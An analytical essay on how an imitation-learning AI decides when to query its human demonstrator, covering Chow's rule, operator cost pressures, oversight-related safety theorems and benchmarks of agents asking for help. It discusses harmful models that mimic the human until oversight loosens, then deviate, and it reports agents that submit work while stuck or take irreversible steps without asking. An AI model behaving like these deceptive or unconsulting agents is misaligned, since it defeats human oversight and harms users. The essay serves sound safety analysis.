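The standard rule for when a machine should hand a decision to a human compares the risk of an error with the cost of asking. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces this research back to 1970, when Chow studied classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories) that could decline to answer. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and declining carries a smaller penalty, c. Under Chow's rule, the program declines whenever its probability of being wrong is greater than c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two categories and c set to 0.2, where the program answers if either category has a probability above 0.8 and otherwise leaves the case to someone else.

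In terms of money, the rule is:

ask if: probability of an error × loss from the error > price of a query

Later research on "learning to defer", which began with Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020), allows for human experts who also make mistakes. Consulting such an expert is worthwhile, according to *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the expert's fee. If the machine errs in 5 per cent of cases and the expert in 2 per cent, asking about every case prevents only three errors per hundred cases. For the cautious imitator, the demonstrator's choice is the standard by definition, so the simpler rule is enough.

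The rule doesn't depend on how often queries occur. If the query rate falls from one step in a hundred to one in ten thousand, a step with a given risk is still just as worth asking about.

Chow also showed that on a graph of errors against declined cases, the slope equals the threshold, a result restated in *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015), a paper on quantum measurement. The first queries prevent the most errors, and the least useful query the program still makes prevents an error with a probability equal to the threshold. An outsider who knows the threshold can therefore work out how large a loss the operator expects from an error. If a query costs $10 and the system asks only when the risk is above 1 in 1,000, the operator is treating an error as a $10,000 loss.

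The cautious imitator has no figure for the loss, but Chow's rule still suggests a value for α. Suppose all the models but one favour an action that would be a catastrophe if the remaining model is right. The probability of catastrophe is then that model's posterior weight. The model should stay in the top set while its weight exceeds the price of a query divided by the loss, so this ratio is a natural choice for α. At $10 a query, the α of 10⁻¹⁴ in the travel-agency simulation would match a loss of $1 quadrillion, which seems absurdly strict for excluding a single model. However, the simulation had 531,441 models, and if nearly all of them were just below the threshold, their combined weight could be about 5 × 10⁻⁹, which would match a loss of about $2 billion.

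### When the operator bears only part of the loss

Suppose a query costs $10 and a serious mistake would do $1 billion of harm. Asking is worthwhile whenever the risk of such a mistake is above 1 in 100 million. But the firm running the system might stand to lose only $10 million, either because it has no other assets or because the victims might be unable to trace the harm to it. It would then save money by asking only when the risk is above 1 in a million.

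When a step's risk falls between these two thresholds, the firm gains by not asking and everybody else loses. Querying the demonstrator on a million steps would cost $10 million. If each step carries a risk of 1 in 2 million, skipping those queries creates $500 million in expected harm, but the firm's expected share is only $5 million, so it comes out $5 million ahead. The firm can therefore choose a threshold a hundred times too loose even if it estimates every probability correctly.

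A firm can also lose more than its victims do, for example if a minor mistake becomes a scandal and drives customers away. It would then ask the demonstrator more often than the harm justifies. The incentive to ask too little is therefore greatest for accidents too large for the firm to pay for.

This explains why an operator might choose a loose threshold from the start, but not why it would loosen the threshold later. If anything, the pressure to do so should fade as queries become rarer. At $10 a query, halving the number of queries saves $50,000 a week when there are 10,000, but only $500 when there are 100. Similarly, the driverless-taxi company Cruise said that further cuts in assistance from its remote helpers would save little.

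### Standby cost

The cautious imitator's queries come at unpredictable times, so somebody qualified has to be available even when no query comes. Keeping one person on duty round the clock takes 168 hours a week, or a little over four full-time jobs, and costs $8,400 a week at $50 an hour. A price of $10 a query assumes instead that the operator can buy human time by the minute. In the table, each answer takes one minute.

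| Queries a week | Share of the time spent answering | Cost per query |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99% | $0.84 |
| 1,000 | 10% | $8.40 |
| 100 | 1% | $84 |
| 10 | 0.1% | $840 |

With only one seat, halving the queries saves nothing in any of these rows, while closing the desk saves $8,400 in each. At low query rates, the operator therefore saves money by dismissing the human, and adjusting the threshold matters mainly because it makes that possible. The operator can't close the desk while 100 queries a week still need answers, but it can raise α until no queries remain.

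Standby cost also makes it easy to misapply Chow's rule. While the demonstrator is on duty with nothing to do, one more query adds only a delay, so the operator should ask more often, not less. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) derives the best policy for a language model that can pass questions to a limited group of experts. The policy accounts for the extra waiting each query causes for later ones, so a risk that justifies a query when the experts are free may not justify one when the queue is long.

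A manager who divides the wage bill by the number of queries gets a very different price per query. At 100 queries a week, each one appears to cost $84, and a firm that can lose $10 million would stop asking the demonstrator when the risk is below about 1 in 119,000. If the looser threshold halves the number of queries, the apparent price doubles to $168, which seems to justify loosening the threshold again. The wage bill stays the same until the desk closes, so loosening the threshold saves nothing before then.

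The full $8,400 does count when deciding whether to keep the desk open at all. A firm that can lose $10 million saves money by closing the desk once the demonstrator prevents a catastrophe less often than about once every 1,200 weeks. If the harm would be $1 billion, the desk is worth keeping until the rate falls below about once every 119,000 weeks.

Savings are more gradual in a large operation. If queries fall by a tenth, an operator with 100 filled seats can close about ten of them and save $84,000 a week, so it has a reason to adjust the threshold long before it considers closing the desk. A small operator can reduce standby cost by having someone on call at home, which makes answers slower, or by sharing a demonstrator with other firms, which works only if the firms want their systems to imitate the same person.

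### What a clean record proves

An operator that wants to remove the human demonstrator can point to a long period without accidents. After n independent steps without an accident, the accident rate per step could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. This is because the probability of n steps without an accident is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the accident rate per step, and it falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n.

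To show that the risk per step is below 1 in a million, the operator therefore needs 3 million clean steps, which would take an agent that acts every 30 seconds nearly three years. Showing that the risk is below 1 in 100 million takes 300 million clean steps, or 285 years for the same agent. A fleet of 10,000 agents could finish those in under eleven days, but agents that run the same models tend to make the same mistakes in the same situations. Their steps would not be independent, so 300 million of them may provide only as much evidence as far fewer independent steps.

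The operator also achieved its clean record with the human present. Suppose the imitator has taken 10 million steps without an accident and queried the demonstrator on 0.1 per cent of them. The record shows that the imitator and the demonstrator together have an accident rate of at most about three in 10 million steps. It doesn't show what the imitator would have done alone on the 10,000 steps where it queried, which are the steps where its models disagreed. If one in a hundred of its choices on those steps would have caused an accident, running without the human would have led to 100 accidents over the same period.

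The operator could collect better evidence by recording, at every query, what the imitator's top-ranked model would have done. Suppose that none of 10,000 recorded choices was dangerous. The true share of dangerous choices could still be 3 in 10,000. With $1 billion at stake, the expected loss could then be as high as $300,000 per query. Even a firm that can lose only $10 million would risk an expected loss of up to $3,000 to save $10.

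A system that decides for itself when to ask can also become overconfident and never find out. In the setting that Saketos and colleagues study, the system learns whether an answer was right only if an expert reviews it. It also has a confidence signal, such as how many of several attempts gave the same answer. If a few lucky results make some level of confidence look reliable, a simple learner stops sending those cases for review, so it gets no further evidence to correct its estimate. The proposed algorithm therefore assumes the lowest accuracy that is plausible given the reviewed cases. If experts have found no errors in N reviews, in a run planned for 50,000 rounds, the algorithm allows for an error rate of about 13/N, regardless of how many other answers went unreviewed.

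The cautious imitator learns only from queries, so an operator that raises α because of a clean record cuts off the evidence that could show the decision to be wrong. Raising α also weakens the paper's safety theorems.

### Thresholds that follow a budget

Chow's rule uses the possible loss to determine when to ask. Designers of robots that learn by imitation have sometimes started instead from how much human time is available. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) lets the user choose the share of time steps at which the robot should request help.

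The robot has several versions of its learned behaviour, each trained on a different sample of the human's demonstrations, and it measures a situation's novelty by how much their outputs differ. It also estimates its risk of failing the task. It hands control to the human when either measure passes its threshold. The algorithm sets each threshold so that it is exceeded in the chosen share of the situations the robot has already visited. With a budget of 1 per cent, the robot asks for help when a situation is more novel or riskier than 99 per cent of those it has seen.

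Hoque and colleagues tested a 1 per cent budget on a simulated robot that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. Novelty triggered hand-overs on 1.15 per cent of steps and risk on 0.79 per cent. After training, the robot succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts alone and in all 20 attempts when it could request help. In a separate study, ten people each looked after three simulated robots while playing a memory game with cards. The robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks, against 5.1 with the next best method, and the people found 33 pairs of cards instead of 21. A physical surgical robot routing a cable around pegs succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts alone and in all 15 with help available.

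The method makes good use of a fixed amount of human time, but the budget doesn't depend on how much damage a failure would do. The risk threshold would stay the same if a failure became ten times as damaging while the work didn't change. If harder work made every situation twice as risky, the threshold would also double once the robot had seen enough of the new situations, and the robot would ask for help about as often as before.

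Hoque and colleagues suggest that the budget could be much lower at night, when fewer operators are available. A shortage of people raises the price of a query, so Chow's rule also allows some loosening at night. The amount of loosening depends on the possible loss, and a robot that can safely stop could wait until morning instead.

*To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) also takes the budget as given and looks for the cases where a human's contribution helps most. It adds that handing over the whole decision can waste information. In its medical example, the machine has a patient's vital signs and the doctor knows what the patient has said, so a model that combines the two can do better than either alone.

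### How scoring affects whether AI agents ask

Today's AI agents have no α that an operator could read. Whether they ask for help depends largely on how developers train and test them. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested when agents ask for help on 300 programming and database tasks. In each task, three to five pieces of information that the agent needs are missing, obscured or contradictory. Most of these gaps become visible only once the agent has started work. The agent can send questions to a program that stands in for a human colleague. If a question is about one of the gaps, the program supplies the missing information. Otherwise, it replies that the question is irrelevant.

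The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts. Newer models have since replaced all four.

| Model | Database tasks, all information given | Database tasks, agent must ask | Programming tasks, all information given | Programming tasks, agent must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 67.3 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 67.3 | 1.3 |
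| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 84.7 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 69.1 | 9.4 |

The models could do most of the work when they had all the information, but when some was missing, they rarely found out what it was. The GPT models mostly went ahead on false assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6 more often noticed a problem, but in 45 per cent of one class of its failures it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway.

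Trinh and colleagues blame the usual benchmarks, which give an agent that guesses a missing requirement correctly by luck the same score as one that asks. Their score, Ask-F1, penalises both silence and excessive questioning. It is the harmonic mean of the share of gaps the agent resolves and the share of its questions that are relevant. An agent that resolves four of five gaps but asks 50 questions to do so scores only 14.5 per cent.

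They also trained a smaller model with a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it also got a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. After training, it asked better questions and solved more tasks, including tasks of the kind it had not trained on.

These rewards amount to a version of Chow's rule. In a task with four gaps, a relevant question earns 0.3 at once and another 0.25 at the end, so asking is worthwhile when the chance of hitting a gap is above about 15 per cent. Trebling the penalty to 0.3 would raise that break-even point to about 35 per cent, and the model would learn to ask less. A developer can loosen the threshold by changing one number in training, and the change would not appear in any setting of the finished product.

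Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, tested whether models that say they would ask actually do so. The benchmark has 156 short scenarios about everyday work such as files, calendars and purchases. In each, the model must act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. They include 48 matched pairs designed to differ in only one respect, such as whether the user could undo the action. Ten models judged all the scenarios and then received 48 of them as tasks to carry out with simulated tools.

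Every model asked the user less often when it did the work than when it judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate of asking fell from 47.5 to 4.2 per cent of cases, and Gemini 3.6 Flash's fell from 40 to 6.7 per cent. The two versions of the test differed in several ways. When the models did the work, for example, they had to construct the action themselves, and the instructions never mentioned permission. Pochampally therefore can't say what caused the drop. But an operator who relies on how a model judges proposed actions could greatly overestimate how often it will ask when it does the work.

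A model can also score well on the benchmark without considering the possible loss. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the human annotators more often than any other model, in 73.4 per cent of scenarios, yet raising the stakes didn't change how often it acted in any of the 12 pairs designed to test this. Pochampally also wrote a simple keyword rule after seeing the scenarios. It matched the annotators more often than eight of the ten models did, but its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. The annotators were three computer science students, who often disagreed with one another, so their labels are only a rough standard.

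*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ by a single change, and the agent should complete one and refuse or ask for clarification in the other. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so it can't raise its score by always acting or always refusing. The best of 17 models handled both tasks correctly in 59.5 per cent of pairs, and 13 models stayed below 50 per cent. Some agents recognised the problem too late. They cancelled a flight, for example, before checking whether they could book a replacement.

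### How users' approval habits change

Users of AI coding agents decide how often the agent has to ask for approval, and experienced users more often let it run without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which at the time asked for approval of each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent.

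Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. That may be true, though people who reach 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start. Watching works only if the user notices the mistake in time, whereas a query makes the system wait.

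The move away from approvals may have little to do with a justified increase in trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that people may keep approving requests out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent still often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. The freedom developers gave their agents also varied more between developers than between activities. If developers followed Chow's rule, the danger of the activity should have mattered more.

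*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or exposing files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval. Some of these users knowingly accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. The reports don't show how much more dangerous automatic approval is, because nobody knows what share of all sessions used it.

In August 2026 Anthropic stopped asking users for permission by default on several of its plans. An automated check now reviews each action and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97 per cent of permission requests. In a test with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6 per cent of the time, while the automated check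 blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result and also reports that business customers who adopted the automated check complete about 25 per cent more pieces of work. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Still, the experiment shows how an operator can ask so often that the answers become nearly worthless, and then cite the poor answers as a reason to stop asking. The imitator's demonstrator has a somewhat different task, because they must answer each query by choosing an action and can't simply click "approve".

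### When a looser threshold is right

Users can catch more mistakes when they are asked less often. Suppose a strict setting produces 100 requests in a session, one of them dangerous. If the dangerous request comes near the end, the user has about a 5 per cent chance of catching it. A looser setting produces only ten requests but lets one in five dangerous actions go ahead without asking. If the user catches 17 per cent of the dangerous actions that still prompt a request, the overall chance of catching one is about 14 per cent. The benefit has a limit, because a human who hardly ever answers may lose the skill to answer well.

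Asking too often is also a problem in itself. The models in DelegationBench held back in 19 to 29 per cent of the scenarios where most annotators would have let them act. If an action is harmless or easy to reverse, the loss that Chow's rule assigns to a mistake is small, and the interruption may be worse than the mistake. Anthropic's February study estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions its models took for business customers were irreversible.

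An operator can therefore have good reasons to ask less often, such as evidence that errors are less likely than it thought or a new way to undo them. A smaller staff is a weaker reason, because it makes queries harder to answer without reducing the harm a mistake would do. Even with a good reason, the operator could stop asking only about actions that are easy to undo and keep a strict threshold for the rest. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more freedom, more than half of the answers were requests for similar protection, such as limits on what the agent can do or a way to reverse its actions.

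Selective asking works well enough in at least some cases. When Pochampally gave three models written rules about when to ask, they made the right decision 97 to 100 per cent of the time. Anthropic's automated check also treats actions differently according to the possible damage, and the company still recommends that people themselves review an agent's high-stakes changes to systems already in use.

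## What does a looser threshold do to the safety guarantee?

The safety results for the cautious imitator depend on one condition, that the true model of the demonstrator is in the top set at every step. In their second theorem, Cohen and colleagues prove a minimum probability for this:

P(the true model is in the top set at every step) ≥ 1 − α/w

As before, w is the prior weight of the true model. The minimum applies to the whole run, however long it lasts. If α is a thousandth of w, the chance that the true model ever drops out is at most 0.1 per cent. If α is at least w, the theorem provides no guarantee.

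### Why the true model usually keeps its place

The proof tracks the inverse of the true model's weight. In the example with three models, suppose Z is the true one, with a weight of 0.1 and so an inverse of 10. When queried, the human picks A with probability 0.2, which cuts Z's weight to 0.025 and raises the inverse to 40. The human picks B with probability 0.8, which raises Z's weight to 0.4 and cuts the inverse to 2.5. The average inverse after the query is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 10, the same as before.

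For any set of models, a run of unusual answers can lower the true model's weight, but the inverse of that weight never rises on average. A quantity that is never negative and never rises on average has at most a one-in-k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. For the true model's weight to fall from w to α, its inverse must grow by a factor of w/α, which has a chance of at most α/w. A model whose weight is above α is always in the top set, so the chance that the true model ever leaves that set is also at most α/w.

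In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) reuse the theorem for a different safety check and compare the inverse weight to a share price. If the price doesn't rise on average, an investor has at most a one-in-k chance of multiplying their money by k, because a higher chance would make buying the share profitable on average.

### What the other theorems need

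If the true model is in the top set, the imitator acting alone takes each action with at most the human's own probability. The human chooses instead with probability θ, which adds at most θ times the human's probability of that action. The combined system is therefore at most 1 + θ times as likely as the human to take any given action. The table applies this to the three models. Z is the true model, so the human would pick A with probability 0.2.

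| α | Imitator picks A alone | Human picks A after a query | Total for A | Limit if Z were in the top set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

In the first row, the system picks A more often than the human would, but stays within the limit. In the other two rows, Z is outside the top set, the limit no longer applies, and the system picks A more than four times as often as the human would.

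Theorems 3 to 5 extend this comparison to a whole run. Theorem 3 concerns the gap between the imitator's unaided probabilities and the human's. While the true model is in the top set, this gap equals θ, so Theorem 1 also limits the expected sum of the cubed gaps, and the imitator converges to the human. Theorem 4 compares entire histories by limiting the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures the average evidence an observer would collect that the imitator, not the human, had been in charge. The limit grows with the number of steps to the power 2/3, so the evidence per step goes to zero. Under Theorem 5, an event that would be extremely unlikely with the human in charge throughout stays unlikely with the imitator.

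Theorems 4 and 5 also assume that the world and the human react to what is done, not to who did it. A client who behaves differently after learning that a machine is answering would violate this assumption.

Loosening the threshold by raising α weakens the guarantee in Theorem 2. For an action that the human would never take, the chance that the system ever takes it is at most α/w, so multiplying α by ten multiplies that bound by ten. Raising α also makes the bounds in Theorems 3 to 5 smaller until α gets close to w, because each contains the ceiling from Theorem 1. Those bounds apply only to runs in which the true model never drops out, so an operator that looked only at them could miss the loss and conclude that a looser threshold had made the system safer.

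### What a tenfold rise in α costs and saves

Suppose that w is one in a million and that there are two possible actions.

| α | Chance that the true model ever drops out | Ceiling on the sum of θ³ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | at most 0.1% | 5 × 10³⁴ |
| 10⁻⁸ | at most 1% | 5 × 10³¹ |
| 10⁻⁷ | at most 10% | 5 × 10²⁸ |
| 10⁻⁶ | no guarantee | 5 × 10²⁵ |

Each tenfold rise in α makes the guarantee ten times weaker and lowers the upper limit on querying by a factor of 1,000. If an operator starts at 10⁻⁹ and later switches to 10⁻⁷, the 10 per cent figure applies unless the operator can show that the true model's weight has increased in the meantime.

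Both columns contain only upper bounds. Even in the last row, the bound on queries allows a query at every step until the run exceeds about 5 × 10²⁵ steps. That bound was just as uninformative about the 487 queries in the travel-agency simulation. An operator therefore can't use Theorem 1 to work out how much of the demonstrator's time a looser setting would save.

Theorem 5's bound is also uninformative for the simulation unless the human's own probability of causing the event is below e^(−6 × 10¹⁹), a decimal that begins with about 27 quintillion zeros. Theorem 2 is much more useful there. With α at 10⁻¹⁴ and w at 1 in 531,441, the chance that the system ever recommends a restaurant without a feature the client always wants is at most about 1 in 190 million.

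The true model's real chance of dropping out may be far below α/w or close to it. Bengio and colleagues construct a case where the true model's weight can fall almost as far as the limit allows. A rival model is certain of the first outcome, while the true model gives it a small probability. If that outcome happens, the true model's weight is multiplied by about that probability. The two models make identical predictions from then on, so the true model never regains the lost weight. This rival does no harm because the agreement is permanent, but a rival that agreed for a long time and then differed could do a great deal of harm.

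Another experiment tested how α affects safety in a simulated slot machine with ten arms. A game lasted up to 25 steps, and the machine exploded if a reward went above a limit, so high-paying arms were dangerous. The agent started with 1,024 equally likely theories of how the arms paid. A guardrail selected a top set of theories using the imitator's rule and blocked an arm if any of them gave it too high a chance of causing an explosion. The guardrail rarely blocked anything when α was near 1, and explosions were frequent, while near 0 it blocked almost everything and the agent earned little. Raising α increased reward up to a point, but under the loosest limit on risk, early explosions eventually reduced it.

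With 1,024 theories, α/w reaches one when α is about 0.001, and the theorem guarantees nothing above that. At larger values of α, the guardrail's most pessimistic theory was still at least as pessimistic as the truth much more often than the theorem required, but most of these successes came from the less dangerous arms. When an arm's true chance of explosion was one half, a guardrail with a high α usually underestimated that chance. An operator that tested a looser threshold by its average performance could miss this failure.

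### Why nobody can look up w

To choose α, an operator needs to know w, the prior weight on the true model. But the operator can only estimate w, because the true model is unknown and has to be learned. Cohen and colleagues advise setting α a few orders of magnitude below w, but say that estimating w is "something we cannot offer general guidance on", because it depends entirely on the prior. If the models are programs, for example, w depends on the length of the true program, which in turn depends on the programming language.

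A wrong guess about w does not show in the system's ordinary behaviour. Suppose an operator believes that w is 10⁻⁶ and sets α at 10⁻⁸, for a failure bound of 1 per cent. If w is really 10⁻⁸, the bound is 100 per cent, which guarantees nothing. Queries may still be rare, because the models in the top set can agree with each other even if the true model is not among them.

A commenter under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* described a case where a looser threshold could be fatal. There are 10 billion equally weighted models, and all the wrong ones predict the human correctly until the human is distracted, then predict the same action, which kills the human. With α at 10⁻⁴, the top set holds only 10,000 models, so the true one has a one-in-a-million chance of being among them. If it isn't, the imitator takes the fatal action without a query. With α below 10⁻¹⁰, every model is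 in the top set. The imitator behaves the same way until the human is distracted, but then the true model predicts a different action from the others, and the imitator asks the human.

In the same discussion, Cohen pointed out an advantage of the design. The operator has to guess only the prior weight of the truth, not how likely the human is to fall into each of the countless traps the world might contain.

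### If the operators "quietly increase alpha"

While α is low enough to keep the correct model in the top set, a harmful model can do little more than shift a small amount of probability between actions that the human might really take. Its only other option is to keep predicting correctly in case the operators "quietly increase alpha", which Cohen considered a poor prospect.

An operator has several commercial reasons, given in earlier sections, to loosen the threshold. It would probably cite the system's good record, but that record is no evidence for one model over another if both have made the same predictions so far. If a correct model and a harmful one have given the same probabilities at every step, the ratio of their weights is the same after a billion steps as it was before the first.

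Cohen and colleagues use this fact in a proof in their 2024 paper on reward-seeking agents. If an instruction to behave differently after some event is added to any model of the human, the new model is a little longer and so has less prior weight. If the addition takes 20 bits, the new model has about a millionth of the original's weight, and that ratio stays the same until the event happens, no matter how much data comes in.

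Raising α would be harmless in that case, because it drops the models with the least weight first, and the altered model would leave the top set long before the correct one. It would be dangerous if harmful models had more weight than the correct model, as Christiano thought they might by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. Raising α would then remove the correct model and leave the harmful ones, so no remaining model would disagree at the next deviation. The operator couldn't tell the two cases apart from the system's clean record, because the low α used until then would have protected the system in both.

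Harmful models of this kind may be rare or may not exist. Christiano pointed out that if Cohen was right and the correct model is simpler than any harmful one, nobody would need a special solution, because engineers could use the simplest model that fits. Cohen accepted this, called it "my mainline opinion" and explained that the work was for the case where that opinion is wrong. On this view a low α protects against something unlikely, and an operator could reasonably ask how low to set it, but couldn't work that out from the system's record.

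The record has the same gap even if none of the models is harmful. Two such models of a travel agent could make the same predictions about every restaurant but different ones about what the agent would do if a client were trapped by a flood. These errors should do less damage than deliberate ones, because nothing times them for the worst possible moment. But an imitator with a loose threshold might not ask the human about the flood, whereas a strict threshold would make it ask.

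### Raising α, capping queries and removing the human

Besides loosening the threshold, an operator can cut the cost of the demonstrator by capping the number of queries or dismissing the person. All three measures lower the query rate, but they damage the guarantee in different ways.

| Change | What fails | Where the leftover probability θ goes | When circumstances change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising α | Theorem 2 weakens, and the guarantees in Theorems 3 to 5 weaken with it | To the human, but there is less of it | The imitator can still learn, as long as its top models sometimes disagree |
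| Capping the number of queries | Theorems 1 and 3 to 5, once the cap is reached | The operator has to choose a substitute | The imitator can notice disagreement but can't resolve it until someone lifts the cap |
| Removing the human | Theorems 1 and 3 to 5, from that day on | The operator has to choose a substitute | Nobody can supply an answer, even if the operator wants one |

If α is too high, the imitator can sometimes recover, but only if it still queries the human. In the three-model example, it never queries when α is 0.5, so it can't recover. When α is 0.2, Z starts outside the top set, but X and Y still disagree enough for a query on one step in ten. On average, the imitator takes nine steps alone before the first query and picks A on eight of them. The human then answers B four times in five, which puts Z in the lead and brings it into the top set. Eight mistakes are tolerable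 if A is a bad restaurant, but not if A is irreversible.

With a cap or no human at all, Theorem 2 still holds, because the weights no longer change and the true model can't lose its place. But the disagreement no longer shrinks either. Theorem 1 relies on the imitator learning from each answer, so without answers θ can stay high for ever. The system's safety then depends on what the operator does with the leftover probability. The next table uses the three models with α at 0.05, where θ is 0.7 and the human would pick A with probability 0.2.

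| What happens instead of a query | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of no action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system stops | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| The system scales up its own probabilities to sum to one | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| The top-ranked model decides | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 |

Stopping preserves the most important protection, which is that the system is never more likely than the human to take any given action, as long as the true model is in the top set. Cohen and colleagues (2024) also let their agent refuse to act, though they would rather have it ask a human whenever one is available. In an extreme case, the top models might have no action in common, so the system would never act. Stopping can also be dangerous, for example in a moving car.

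Scaling up the probabilities keeps the system working, and the system still never takes an action that the true model rules out. But other actions can become up to 1/(1 − θ) times as likely as they would be with the human, which is 3.3 times in this example. Letting the top-ranked model decide removes even the protection against actions that the human would never take. That option is the easiest to build and never leaves a customer waiting, so an operator competing with an autonomous rival would be tempted to choose it.

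Christiano described a further weakness of capping the total number of queries. Suppose an operator will answer only a billion queries and there are a billion competent harmful models. The operator should then expect at least as much harm as the billionth-best opportunity would allow, because otherwise one of the models could have done more harm by acting at a different time. Cohen objected that a query happens only when some model deviates. A model that deviates loses its place, and it gains nothing by using up the budget for the others.

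The impossibility result of Plaut and colleagues, for a mentor whose behaviour can be arbitrarily hard to learn, also applies to any fixed cap on the total number of queries. It holds even if the mentor could have avoided every catastrophe with certainty. A daily cap is less harmful, provided that the system waits until the next day once it has used up its queries, because the cap then delays learning without ending it.

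Dismissing the human can also corrupt the data if the software keeps sending queries. In the example with 10 billion models, the commenter considered what would happen after the human died. Each unanswered query would count as a decision to do nothing, so models of a person who does nothing would gain weight, and the system would eventually stop acting. The same could happen if an operator dismissed its demonstrator and left the software unchanged.

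New situations will keep arising after the learning has stopped. Cohen and colleagues proved in a 2024 paper that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. So however long a system has run, it can still meet something easy to describe that has never happened before. An imitator that can no longer query the demonstrator will have to rely on its models' existing guesses.

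### A safer way to need fewer queries

An operator can reduce queries without weakening the guarantee by extending the initial period when the demonstrator takes every action. Cohen and colleagues treat the true model's weight at the end of this pre-training as the new w. Each step on which models holding half the weight confidently predict a wrong action roughly doubles the true model's weight. Ten such steps would raise it from one in a million to about one in a thousand. The operator could then set α at 10⁻⁶, the loosest value in the earlier table, and still have a failure bound of 0.1 per cent. The ceiling on the sum of θ³ would be about a trillion times lower than with α at 10⁻⁹ and no pre-training.

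In the three-model example, suppose the human takes ten steps first and picks B eight times and A twice, as a person described by Z typically would. Z's weight rises from 10 per cent to 99.9 per cent. Even with α at 0.5, the imitator picks A with a probability of 0.2, just as the human would, and makes no queries. Without those ten steps, it picked A with a probability of 0.9 at the same setting.

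Pre-training has to include situations in which the models disagree. If only one wrong model makes a mistake at each step, the true model gains almost no weight from any single answer. The operator also can't observe the true model's weight directly, so it needs some other argument that the weight has risen. Pre-training does not remove harmful models that predict the human perfectly throughout. If they outweigh the true model by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ at the start, they still do at the end, and α would have to be below 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

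## Does a rarely consulted human still help, and could a model take its place?

The imitator's guarantees compare it with a human who does the whole job. Theorems 4 and 5 also assume that the human responds only to the actions and their results, regardless of who took the actions. But a travel agent who answers only ten queries a week may lose skills that she would keep by making every recommendation. If her answers get worse because the imitator does the rest of the work, the assumption fails, and the system at best matches a human who is out of practice.

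### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic reason to expect such a decline. In the process plants and aircraft it discusses, machines do the routine work and a person takes over when something goes wrong. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, which removes the easy tasks that used to give the operator practice for the hard ones.

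Manual skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly expert operator who has only been watching may handle the controls like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. According to Bainbridge, manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to act at once has no time to do this.

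The same problem could make queries more expensive. In the illustration with 10,000 agents, each answer took five minutes. If the demonstrators needed 15 minutes because they first had to catch up with the argument, the cost of paying them would rise from $1.3 million to about $4 million.

Bainbridge also cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. The imitator avoids this problem because it decides when to call the human. But Bainbridge also asks who would notice if an automatic alarm failed, and an imitator whose α is too high raises the same question, because it acts without querying the demonstrator, who then has no reason to look.

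Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training people, because they so rarely have to step in. Her paper contains few measurements, but later researchers have tested parts of the argument.

### Doctors who work with AI

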